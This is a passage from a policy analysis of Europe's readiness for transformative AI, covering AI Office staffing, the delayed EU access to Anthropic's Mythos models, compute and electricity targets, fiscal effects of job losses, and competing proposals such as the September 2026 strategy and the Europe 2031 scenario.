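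The programme also has general objectives, such as resilience, under which officials could recommend preparing for much faster AI. But nobody has defined what would count as a shortfall in preparation, so officials cannot measure it precisely, as they can with adoption.

Setting a target doesn't guarantee meeting it. The EU wants 20% of world semiconductor revenue by 2030 but has 8.8%. It will probably reach its target for edge nodes (small computing sites close to where data arises) ahead of schedule, but its overall computing capacity is still far short of demand. Some of Europe's shortfalls would therefore exist whatever officials believed about AI.

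### The study of December 2025

The fullest assessment of European readiness is the RAND Europe and Centre for Future Generations study. Negele and colleagues reviewed about 300 academic papers, government reports and industry analyses between July and November 2025. To estimate when AGI might arrive, they combined expert surveys, forecasting platforms and quantitative models. They also checked whether a lack of computing power, data or better algorithms was likely to stop progress before then. They concluded that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

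This window is the researchers' judgement, and they gave no probability for it. They chose and weighed the material themselves, and their core review covered only English-language publications. But they only needed to show that AGI was plausible enough to plan for, which takes much less evidence than predicting it.

Europe's preparedness was judged by three tests: whether governments understand what is happening at the frontier of AI, whether Europe has the resources and bargaining power to secure access to advanced AI, and whether its strategies are coherent and properly funded. Europe did poorly on all three. Since then, the main figures have changed little or worsened.

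| Measure | Study, December 2025 | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of AGI | Plausibly 2030 to 2040, or earlier | AI has since beaten most forecasts, especially in mathematics |
| EU share of world AI compute | Nearly 5%, against about 75% for the United States and 14% for China | Less than 5% for Europe, according to Snabe's blueprint |
| Lag of European models | 6 to 12 months | The Commission wrote in July 2026 that the gap was widening |
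| Funding for oversight | €46 million for the AI Office, £100 million for the British institute | Britain has pledged another £240 million |

The compute figures are rough because they come from a dataset that covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputers and overrepresents government machines. Europe relies heavily on public supercomputers, so its true share could be lower.

With the extra pledge, the British institute's funding comes to about €386 million, more than eight times the AI Office's starting budget of €46 million. The ratio probably exaggerates the present gap because it uses the Office's starting budget rather than its current one.

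Negele and colleagues recommended that von der Leyen commission an "AGI Preparedness Report", ideally within six months. It would cover how Europe could benefit from AGI while remaining sovereign, how its institutions and societies could cope with rapid change, and how it could help keep the world stable. The lead author would need technical credibility, the highest political standing and freedom from political pressure. A small team of experts would support the author, if necessary on several times normal EU pay. The European Council would discuss the report at a dedicated event.

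Negele and colleagues defend asking for a report, arguing that a wrong decision could waste hundreds of billions of euros and that AGI would affect too many policy areas for one department to plan alone. They acknowledge that a report may seem a weak response to an urgent problem, since a year after Draghi's report the EU had fully implemented only 43 of its 383 recommendations.

The Commission doesn't appear to have commissioned the report. Snabe's appointment comes closest, since he has high standing, a ten-month deadline and von der Leyen's attention, but his subject is industrial AI. The Commission has acted on parts of the diagnosis, mostly after a single American model showed how little access Europe had.

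### Watching the frontier

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to figures Virkkunen gave a member of the European Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A month later, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 people. The two counts may cover slightly different groups. Five members of the Parliament had warned in May that the Office's resources did not match its tasks.

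The Commission was recruiting more staff when enforcement began in August, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times the size of the safety unit in June. If the Office grew at that pace, it would be fully staffed just as the study's window for AGI began.

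Lack of money is a poor explanation for this shortfall, because the roughly €1 billion for Apply AI is more than 20 times the AI Office's starting budget. Negele and colleagues think the main obstacle to monitoring is a lack of political will, since Europe has the experts. The normal technology view plausibly contributes to the shortfall, because a government that expects slow change has little reason to pay people to look for sudden change.

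Two other causes have little to do with expectations. The AI Office must follow EU pay scales and hiring procedures, while Britain exempted its institute from many civil service rules and assembled a team of leading researchers within three months. EU treaties also leave national security to member states, so the Office has no mandate for defence work.

Member states could fill that gap, but Germany had no equivalent institute when the study appeared. The British institute has a team that studies where AI is heading, tracks warning signs and writes briefs for government decisions. Germany had AI units in the Chancellery and five ministries, among other bodies, but no central team to assess frontier AI for all of them, so a minister who wanted such a brief had no obvious team to ask for one.

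### Waiting for Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave it only to selected organisations to test before a wider release. The Next Web reported in June that about 40 vetted American companies and some government bodies had access at first, followed by British financial institutions. Britain's AI Security Institute was among the first testers outside the United States, but no EU body had access.

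Commission officials met Anthropic four or five times, without much progress at first. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament demanded access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic declined the Parliament's invitation to a hearing, citing short notice. OpenAI, by contrast, gave the Commission access to a new model, according to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance.

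After a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May, Anthropic offered ENISA access to its advanced AI security model, but the EU first had to set up a secure way to use it, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Chen (2026) reports in *Anthropic is complying with a government order* that on 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early users, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to the older preview.

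Washington lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to general use, but Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Some reports in July had said ENISA already had access, apparently mistaking the offer for actual access.

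ENISA waited five months after the first announcement and more than three after the offer. The American order was in force for only 18 days of that time, although the restrictions that followed may have caused further delay. According to Techzine, Bloomberg reported that the two sides spent months negotiating the nature and scope of access. ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The EU can therefore receive a powerful model quickly when the supplier is willing and Washington doesn't object.

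ENISA is allowed to use Mythos 5 only for defence, and in September it did not have the newer version, 5.1. The British institute did not have it either, according to an insider cited by Techzine. Britain's early investment in testing had given it access months before the EU, but did not guarantee it access to the next model.

The delay probably did less damage than it might have, because Europeans use much of the same software as Americans and benefit when an American company with early access finds and fixes a flaw. They are more exposed where software is specific to Europe, such as a national health record system that no American company has reason to check.

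People also disagree about what the June order meant. An IAPP commentary argues that it was a security problem in need of governance, not a "kill switch" for Europe. But the order applied by nationality, so a French expert defending a power grid lost access while an American criminal was outside its scope. Whatever Washington's motive, a European hospital that depended on the model would have lost it.

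A cut-off does less harm if there is a good substitute. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the most capable Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. Such a substitute might be good enough for writing patient records, but even a slightly worse model could be nearly useless for finding a flaw before an attacker does. Few European governments would want to put a Chinese model inside a power grid's control system.

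Europe depends on American models mainly because it lacks capital, computing power and top researchers. Its lack of preparation for getting access to those models is easier to trace to the framing of AI as a normal technology. The Commission wrote in Apply AI in October 2025 that frontier models might bring military superiority, so it had reason to arrange access before a crisis. Secure rooms, vetted staff and a standing agreement with each major laboratory would have cost little, but the Commission began work on common access rules only after Mythos.

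The AI Office might not have obtained early access even then, because it can fine the laboratories. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that American laboratories have preferred to have the British institute evaluate their models because it has no regulatory power.

### The July plan

The European Commission presented its response, the *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 7 July 2026. It wanted a blueprint by the end of the year setting out which European organisations should get access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, and under what security conditions. The blueprint would create no new duties for AI companies. ENISA and the Commission's research centre would also build a secure platform for testing how well such models protect networks.

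Users of the platform have to bring their own access keys and pay their own costs. A Polish water company could therefore use the platform to test whether a model would protect its pumps, but only if the supplier had already given the company access to that model.

The AI Act doesn't solve this problem. Since August the AI Office has been able to demand access to a model to evaluate its risks, but Europeans still need the company's consent to use the model to defend a hospital. Bertuzzi notes that companies also dispute whether the Act's rules apply before a model goes on the market. Early access matters most during that period.

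Bertuzzi describes the plan as offering little beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate. That is broadly fair but overlooks one important provision. The European Commission wants the blueprint to include contingency measures for when a company or foreign government restricts or withdraws access. It will also explore whether European governments could buy access jointly. The 2025 strategies lacked this kind of planning, and the Commission proposed it without taking a position on when AGI will arrive.

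The measures cover only AI for cybersecurity, so a tax office or hospital that lost a model it used every day would fall outside them. Yet the same foreign order could cut off access to both kinds of AI. Extending the contingency plan to essential public services would be a modest step.

The plan would also fund an EU centre for evaluating models, but not until 2027. Most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, so European officials currently depend on foreign organisations for both the models and independent evaluations of them.

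The European Commission wrote that the EU "must develop its own sovereign general-purpose frontier AI capabilities", or remain a vulnerable user of systems "that others can suddenly switch off". It put the cost at hundreds of billions of euros, only part of which public money could cover. Two months later, von der Leyen told the Parliament that Europe could do without developing frontier technology, so an official preparing a budget could cite either statement.

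Europe has two bargaining advantages, but Negele and colleagues warn that both are hard to use. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and American AI companies want European customers. However, ASML depends on American technology, including the lasers from its US division, and export controls are mainly up to national governments. Europe also relies on the United States for its defence, so threatening to withhold chip machines could hurt Europe more than it helped.

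### Compute and electricity

Snabe's blueprint aims for 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030. Suppose that Europe has 5% today and that world capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing. After four years the world would have about 39 times as much as now:

2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 ≈ 39

To keep its 5%, Europe would also need 39 times its present capacity. To reach 15%, it would need three times that, or about 117 times its present capacity, which means more than tripling capacity every year for four years.

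The result is sensitive to the growth rate. If world capacity grew only 1.5-fold a year, Europe would need about 15 times its present capacity. Under either assumption, the capacity needed for a fixed share keeps rising, so a plan that seems large in chips or euros can still leave Europe further behind.

Five of the planned gigafactories, for example, would together have about 500,000 advanced chips, while OpenAI alone expected to own well over a million by the end of 2025. The Commission's aim of tripling data centre capacity within five to seven years isn't directly comparable with the 117-fold increase in computing, because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. But even if efficiency rose fourfold by 2030, that increase would need about 29 times as much power as Europe's AI computing uses now.

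The main obstacles here are physical and financial. In 2023 European industry paid 158% more for electricity than American industry, according to Negele and colleagues. National grids are also poorly connected across borders. Data centre permits take 48 months on average, so a company that applied today would get one in December 2030, when the target falls due. EU start-ups attracted only about 6% of world investment in AI start-ups in the first half of 2024.

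The normal-technology framing may have delayed Europe somewhat, but it can hardly explain most of a gap this large. A Commission that firmly expected AGI by 2030 might have set a date earlier than 2035 for meeting demand and pushed harder for faster permits, but it would have had the same grids, prices and investors. France announced €109 billion of AI investment with much the same view of AI as its neighbours.

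Europe could also achieve an important kind of readiness with far less than 15%, because keeping hospitals, tax offices and power grids running during a cut-off takes much less computing power than training a frontier model. There is no public target for how much Europe would need to do this. To work it out, officials would need an inventory of which services depend on which models, and they could start on that without any new chips.

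### A fall in wages

Plans for jobs and tax revenue are the least developed. Suppose AI let euro area employers cut their yearly labour costs of more than €7 trillion by 5%, and the workers affected found no other jobs. Employers would save €350 billion. If governments normally collect about 40% of labour costs in taxes and contributions, they would lose €140 billion a year, before paying any extra unemployment benefit. By comparison, the flexible part of the current EU budget is less than €7 billion a year.

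Governments would recover some of this by taxing higher profits, but much less if the savings went to American AI suppliers or if companies booked their profits in low-tax countries. A finance ministry could estimate these effects in a few weeks with models it already has, so the framing explains the lack of an estimate much better than a shortage of capital or energy does. Nobody budgets for a fall in employment that official forecasts don't contain. Ministers may also prefer not to publish an alarming number.

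Fragmentation would slow the response, because joint EU measures on tax or the budget generally need every government's consent. In 2022 Hungary blocked an €18 billion aid package for Ukraine, which delayed the money and forced the other governments to find another way to fund it. A country whose large service sector lost jobs first might face a similar delay if others had not yet felt any effect.

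The next EU budget, for 2028 to 2034, will cover the first five years of the study's window for AGI. Negele and colleagues call the draft a key test of political priority. The extra flexibility in the Commission's proposal would help in any crisis, but it doesn't settle whether displaced workers should get retraining, a temporary income or something more permanent.

### Preparations that adoption policy makes anyway

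National welfare systems already provide some protection, since unemployment insurance pays people who lose their jobs even if nobody forecast the cause. Adoption policy also adds more to readiness than its critics sometimes acknowledge. The AI Factories could run openly available models if a foreign service stopped. Teams that build modest national language models learn skills a government would need to adapt better ones. A hospital that has organised its data for one AI system can switch to another more easily than one that still keeps paper records, provided its contract lets it take the data along.

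Ordinary cybersecurity work is useful however fast AI progresses. In the July plan, the European Commission asks operators of critical infrastructure to repair software faster and to use existing AI, including open models, to look for flaws. It is spending €200 million on AI-related cybersecurity research by the end of the current budget. It also wants a pilot scheme that matches volunteer-run software projects with organisations willing to help maintain them. Much of Europe's critical infrastructure runs on such software, which already needed this help before Mythos.

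Negele and colleagues write that preparing for fast progress remains useful if progress is slow, while preparing only for slow progress leaves Europe dangerously exposed. The second claim is somewhat too strong, because many of these measures would help in either case. But adoption policy mostly adds users, equipment and skills. If foreign access stopped tomorrow, someone would still have to decide whether a hospital, a bank or the army gets the remaining computing power first, and having more firms that use AI would not help them decide.

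## Proposals to plan for transformative AI, and the case against them

Official European strategies contain few plans for transformative AI, so people outside government have written their own. The most detailed came out on 14 September 2026.

### The September strategy

Schnitzer, Privitera and colleagues (2026) wrote *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* for senior policymakers and took no money or instructions from any company, government or EU institution. Monika Schnitzer chairs Germany's council of economic experts, and Daniel Privitera works at the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank. Their senior council has 14 members, including Philippe Aghion, Margrethe Vestager, the former Irish prime minister Leo Varadkar and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. A few people from industry commented on drafts but had no vote or veto.

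Daron Acemoglu is on the council too, although his forecast of economic growth from AI is among the lowest. Contributors don't necessarily endorse the whole text, and he could want Europe to prepare for large effects while expecting small ones.

According to Nič (2026) in the Czech newsletter *Evropa a špičková AI*, the group defines transformative AI as systems that change the basic structures of society much faster than any earlier technology. On this definition, AI as important as electricity would not count if it took as long to spread. The recommendations are for a scenario in which transformative AI arrives by the end of this decade, which is at the early end of the range Negele and colleagues considered plausible for AGI.

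The case for them rests on four claims, which the group itself calls contestable:

- Transformative AI could arrive within a few years.
- Access to the best models would then be crucial for prosperity and sovereignty.
- Europe has no reliable access to those models.
- Europe will therefore depend on the decisions of foreign governments and companies.

The third claim has the best evidence, since the US government's order in June cut Europeans off from Anthropic's newest models. The second is harder to judge. Nič reports the group's estimate that the market pays a hundred times as much for access to American frontier models as for a European "fast follower". But that ratio reflects what customers choose when they can buy either, so it doesn't measure how much a hospital would lose if it had to use the second-best model.

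The first claim is open to the complaint that scientists made about von der Leyen's 2025 forecast, that such predictions come from companies that profit from them. Limiting industry's role in the drafting only partly answers that complaint. The group's main reply is that it will be too late to start preparing once transformative AI arrives, because data centres take years to build and institutions change even more slowly. Many of the recommendations, such as faster permits, more experts in government and better cyber defences, would be worthwhile even if transformative AI never came. This is a good argument for those measures but a weaker one for the most expensive recommendation, a huge expansion of computing capacity, which would pay off only if demand for AI kept growing.

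### Buying access instead of building a rival

The strategy's three pillars are access to frontier AI, economic strength, and safety. To secure access, Schnitzer and colleagues consider both developing European frontier models and obtaining a firm right to use foreign ones. They concentrate on foreign models because a European project would cost so much. According to Nič, they estimate that a serious attempt to catch up would cost about €800 billion in its first three years. That is about €267 billion a year, close to the average of about €286 billion a year that the Commission has proposed for the entire EU budget from 2028 to 2034.

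They think a half-hearted attempt would probably be the worst option, and this seems right. A laboratory with a quarter of the money could spend €200 billion and still produce models that Europeans could get more cheaply elsewhere.

The group calls its alternative managed dependence, and its central idea is to trade data-centre sites for access to AI models. American and Chinese companies urgently need sites where they can build data centres quickly. Europe has cheap electricity in France, Scandinavia, Spain and Portugal, and old industrial sites with large grid connections in Germany and Poland. A host country would offer a site and a fast permit. In return, the company would guarantee by contract the same access to its models that customers in its home country get, including access to restricted programmes such as Project Glasswing, which initially left out EU bodies.

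The data centre gives the host country a way to enforce the contract. A company that broke its promise could lose its favourable electricity supply or, in an extreme case, see its chips redirected to other users. If the site cost €30 billion and the equipment lasted five years, each month without power would cost the company about €500 million in lost use.

The weakness is that a contract with a company does not bind its government. A company's promise to Poland or France would not have made Washington's June order unlawful, and Washington may soon have more ways to cut off access. According to The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026), the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 that would let the US Commerce Department license remote access to American technology. A large American data centre in Poland would give Poland some leverage, because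 disconnecting it would hurt American investors and users. But Poland depends on the United States militarily, which would make that leverage hard to use.

The trade would also need large-scale construction. Schnitzer said Europe needs another 45 gigawatts for data centres by 2030 to avoid depending on foreign powers for this infrastructure, according to trend.at's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* (2026). She put the investment at around €1.3 trillion, or about €29 billion per gigawatt. European companies could not manage this alone, she said, so the EU should do more to attract foreign investment.

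The plan would use foreign money to make Europe less dependent on foreigners. That can work if where the machines are matters more than who owns them, but Europe would still be far from independent. The plan also assumes very high demand. McKinsey expects demand for data centres in Europe to rise from about 10 gigawatts in 2024 to 35 gigawatts in 2030, according to a submission by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG). The plan's 45 extra gigawatts is well above McKinsey's increase of 25, though the two figures may not measure capacity in quite the same way. Much of the new capacity would have to serve customers outside Europe.

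The group's more than 40 recommendations also include measures useful with or without a deal. They want the EU to bring leading AI experts into its institutions, protect critical infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks, and make Europe the world market leader in testing and security technology. Governments should also prepare for biological threats and loss of control, according to *Rechenleistung, Resilienz, Souveränität* (manage it). An alliance of willing member states would use Europe's strengths in the chip supply chain, above all ASML, as leverage (Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*).

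Vestager thinks Europe has three to five years to change its position, which she says is not long to build and develop what it needs (Madsen (2026), in *Margrethe Vestager slår alarm*). Snabe, the Commission's envoy, gave Europe 12 to 18 months to get moving on industrial AI. Snabe has the more conventional view of AI but set the shorter deadline, so urgency alone is a poor guide to whether someone expects transformative AI.

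Schnitzer and colleagues deliberately leave out how to support AI adoption, the main subject of official strategies. They also leave out military AI, the environment, education and the distribution of the gains from AI. They say all of these questions are important and need urgent attention, but that a single strategy cannot cover everything.

Leaving out adoption is reasonable, since the Commission and national governments have already written a great deal about it. Leaving out the distribution of gains is more serious. Even if Europe won guaranteed access to every frontier model, it would still have to decide who supports the workers those models replace, and official strategies contain very little on that either.

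### Twenty policies for five futures

*AI Preparedness*, by the Centre for Future Generations, which published the 2025 AGI study with RAND Europe, tests more than 40 policies against five possible futures to avoid relying on one forecast. Evaluators considered how urgent and politically feasible each policy was, how hard it would be to carry out, and how well it would work in each future. They also stated their confidence in each policy, and each chose ten favourites. The 20 remaining policies range from hiring AI experts at close to industry pay to building a secure European data centre.

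One proposal would create a single capital market. Governments would harmonise their insolvency laws, financial supervision and market rules, so that a company in Lisbon could raise money from a pension fund in Stockholm without either having to deal with different national systems.

European AI companies could use the money. In 2022 EU pension funds held assets worth 32% of the EU's GDP, compared with 142% in the United States, and they put 0.018% of their assets into venture capital, compared with 1.9% for American funds. If these figures are comparable, American pension funds invest more than 400 times as much in venture capital, relative to GDP, as EU funds do.

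The table shows how CFG expects the policy to perform in each future.

| Future | What happens to AI | Value of a single capital market |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress slows, but use spreads | Useful for funding deployment, but less urgent |
| Big AI | A few companies dominate | Critical, because Europe needs money to build alternatives |
| Arms Race | The United States and China compete and tighten export controls | Critical, because wealthier powers have more options |
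| Diplomacy | An accident or strong evidence of danger leads governments to negotiate | Important, because technical capacity gives Europe influence |
| Takeoff | AI automates its own research and improves very fast | Essential for raising money quickly |

The policy helps in every future, but Draghi had already recommended something similar on ordinary economic grounds. CFG rates the policy's political feasibility as low and its difficulty as high. It would help in the Takeoff scenario only if governments finished the work beforehand, and CFG acknowledges that Europe must already have such capabilities in place.

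CFG preferred robust, politically feasible measures to those that suit only one future. This approach can exclude some of the most valuable precautions, because they are useless in most cases. Suppose an ordinary policy brings a benefit of €2 billion in every future. An emergency income scheme costs €1 billion to prepare, which is wasted in four of the futures, but brings a net benefit of €50 billion in Takeoff. The emergency scheme is the better choice if Takeoff has more than about a 6% chance, but it would do badly in a test that rewards consistency. A government using this method should therefore keep a separate, shorter list of precautions against extreme cases.

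CFG includes one policy that the Commission's strategies lack, protecting national tax bases against job losses caused by AI. It classes this as long-term work because tax reform is slow. But governments should start slow reforms early, particularly if they think Takeoff is possible.

CFG also warns against adopting only some of the policies, arguing that missing parts undermine the rest. European governments rarely adopt whole packages. If Europe adopted these policies at the rate the EU carried out Draghi's recommendations in their first year, it would adopt two of the 20.

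### Europe 2031 and the race

*Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario, reached many more people than most policy papers. A small group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors wrote it and published it on 11 June 2026, the day before the American order cut off foreign users. The story follows a European civil servant who can't persuade superiors to invest faster in AI (Caudron, *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*). By 2031 in the story, the Union is close to falling apart. The United States leads in software and China in robotics and other physical AI, while Washington rations Europe's access to computing power (Science|Business, *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*).

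*Europe 2031* blames incentives and institutions for Europe's decline. It argues that consensus and careful procedure held 27 countries together in calmer times, but now make it safer for officials to put off a hard decision than to act early. On this account, persuading ministers that AI is not a normal technology would help only a little, because the same procedures would still slow them down.

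The argument needs several things to go wrong at once. frederike, in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, lists the main steps:

- AI rivals the industrial revolution but arrives in years.
- There is no cheap way to build frontier models.
- European models are too far behind to rely on.
- Washington and Beijing ban open models, so Europeans can't fall back on them.

If each of the four steps had an 80% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four happening would be only about 41%. But Europe 2031 (2026) describes its scenario as "disciplined imagination, not a prediction", and a 41% chance of such a disaster would be more than enough reason to prepare. It is less clear whether the paper's proposed remedy would work.

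That remedy is mainly to build far more data centres in Europe. Sarah Weiler, a PhD researcher who studies foreign policy, confirmed with one of the writers that this was the main message. In *Europe 2031: A Response*, Weiler (2026) doubts that it would make Europe independent, since the leading AI companies would still be American and might become more powerful if they owned the new centres. Governments might weaken environmental and labour standards to attract the centres. Weiler also thinks the build-out could divert money and attention from other responses to AI, and that the scenario treats a race as inevitable when Europe could work harder on international agreements.

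A commenter defending the scenario compared it to a fire alarm rather than a fire-safety report, because its purpose was to get people to act. The commenter added that Europe can't do much about the power of AI companies or global agreements if it has no power of its own. Weiler largely accepted that a story can serve this purpose, but answered that acting in the wrong direction is worse than not acting.

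Weiler's concern about speeding up AI applies even more clearly to the September strategy. European governments can trade sites for access only if AI companies are short of places to build. In that case, European sites would let the companies add computing power sooner, and so probably develop stronger models sooner. Schnitzer and colleagues can't avoid this problem by declining to build a European frontier model.

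They could reduce it by asking for safety commitments as well as access. For example, a host country might require a company to let European experts test its most capable models before the company uses them internally. This would give governments some influence over the risks that their electricity helped to create.

Caudron wants Europe to leave the AI race and run a "marathon" for the best use of AI in the economy and society. He argues that fear of foreign domination doesn't justify a race, because no superpower could use AI as a military or economic weapon without bringing down the world order. The June order is evidence against this, since it didn't bring down the world order. Caudron may be right about more drastic measures, but a government can do a lot of harm with less drastic ones.

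His main recommendation is close to the Commission's policy of concentrating on adoption. It makes good sense if useful models remain easy to buy, which is also when Europe has the least need to worry about losing the race. The Polish institute PISM had read the Commission's 2025 plan as a bid to lead the race to AGI. Nič writes that Schnitzer and colleagues instead think Europe never entered the race but will bear its consequences anyway.

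Europe also could not end the race by stopping on its own, because it has so little of the world's computing capacity. When Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in September, a spokesperson for Germany's digital ministry said that halting development in Europe was not a viable option, according to trend.at.

### Money and electricity for other things

The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, supports more computing power but wants a plan for society to go with it. In *To compute or not to compute?*, Kuiper (2026) notes that the Commission is investing €30 billion in computing capacity and that this will shape labour markets and society as well as economic security. The centre's associate director therefore wants a "strategy for the social resilience of AI" alongside the technology strategy (Cuomo).

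At the September group's price of €29 billion per gigawatt, €30 billion would pay for about one gigawatt. Most of the money for 45 gigawatts would have to come from private investors, who would not otherwise spend it on schools or retraining. Subsidies and public loans would compete with other spending, however, so the claim that compute takes money from people is partly right.

Electricity is scarcer. Forty-five gigawatts running constantly would use almost 400 terawatt-hours a year, about a seventh of what the EU now generates. If Europe built data centres faster than power stations and grids, households and factories would have to compete with AI companies for power and would probably pay more for it. Schnitzer and colleagues exclude AI's effect on the environment, so they don't settle how much of this burden would be worthwhile.

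The investment could also turn out badly. CSDS's *The AI Storm* (2026), a policy brief from a research centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, warns that the AI industry's finances and political support have become less certain. It recommends a flexible strategy that puts Europe's industrial strengths first but invests in every layer of AI, from chips to applications. If an AI company failed, somebody could buy its European data centre cheaply, but its promise of access to the best models might be worth very little.

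### What the official and alternative plans share

The September strategy and Snabe's blueprint overlap most clearly in their goal of 15% of world AI computing capacity. That goal is not yet official policy, and the Commission still aims to triple data centre capacity, which CFG supports. RAND has advised the Commission to set its targets as a share of world capacity instead, and to build infrastructure that would help the EU negotiate continued access to frontier models.

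The plans have much else in common, though they diverge on foreign access, European frontier models and what to do about wages.

| Subject | European Commission | Schnitzer and colleagues | CFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Triple capacity in five to seven years | 15% of world AI capacity by 2030 | Special zones with faster permits |
| Experts in government | More staff for the AI Office | Leading experts in EU institutions | Pay close to industry levels |
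| Cyber defence | Action plan of July 2026 | Protection of critical infrastructure | AI-powered defence of critical infrastructure |
| Access to foreign models | Planned blueprint for models with advanced cyber skills | Guaranteed access in return for sites | More leverage through chips and industry |
| European frontier models | Frontier AI Initiative | Second choice because of the cost | A jointly run "CERN for AI" |
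| Wages and taxes | Monitoring and retraining | Distribution of gains left out | Reform of national tax bases |

Officials could therefore adopt much of the alternative plans without changing their minds about AI. But they might then build the same data centres on worse terms. A government that wants computing power only for its factories may grant a company land, electricity and a fast permit without asking for access to the company's best models in return. The company has much less reason to agree to such access after it has received them.

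Member states could also undercut one another. If Poland demanded guaranteed access and Spain did not, a company could build in Spain. Common EU conditions for the largest sites would prevent this, and governments would need to agree on them before approving the new data centres.
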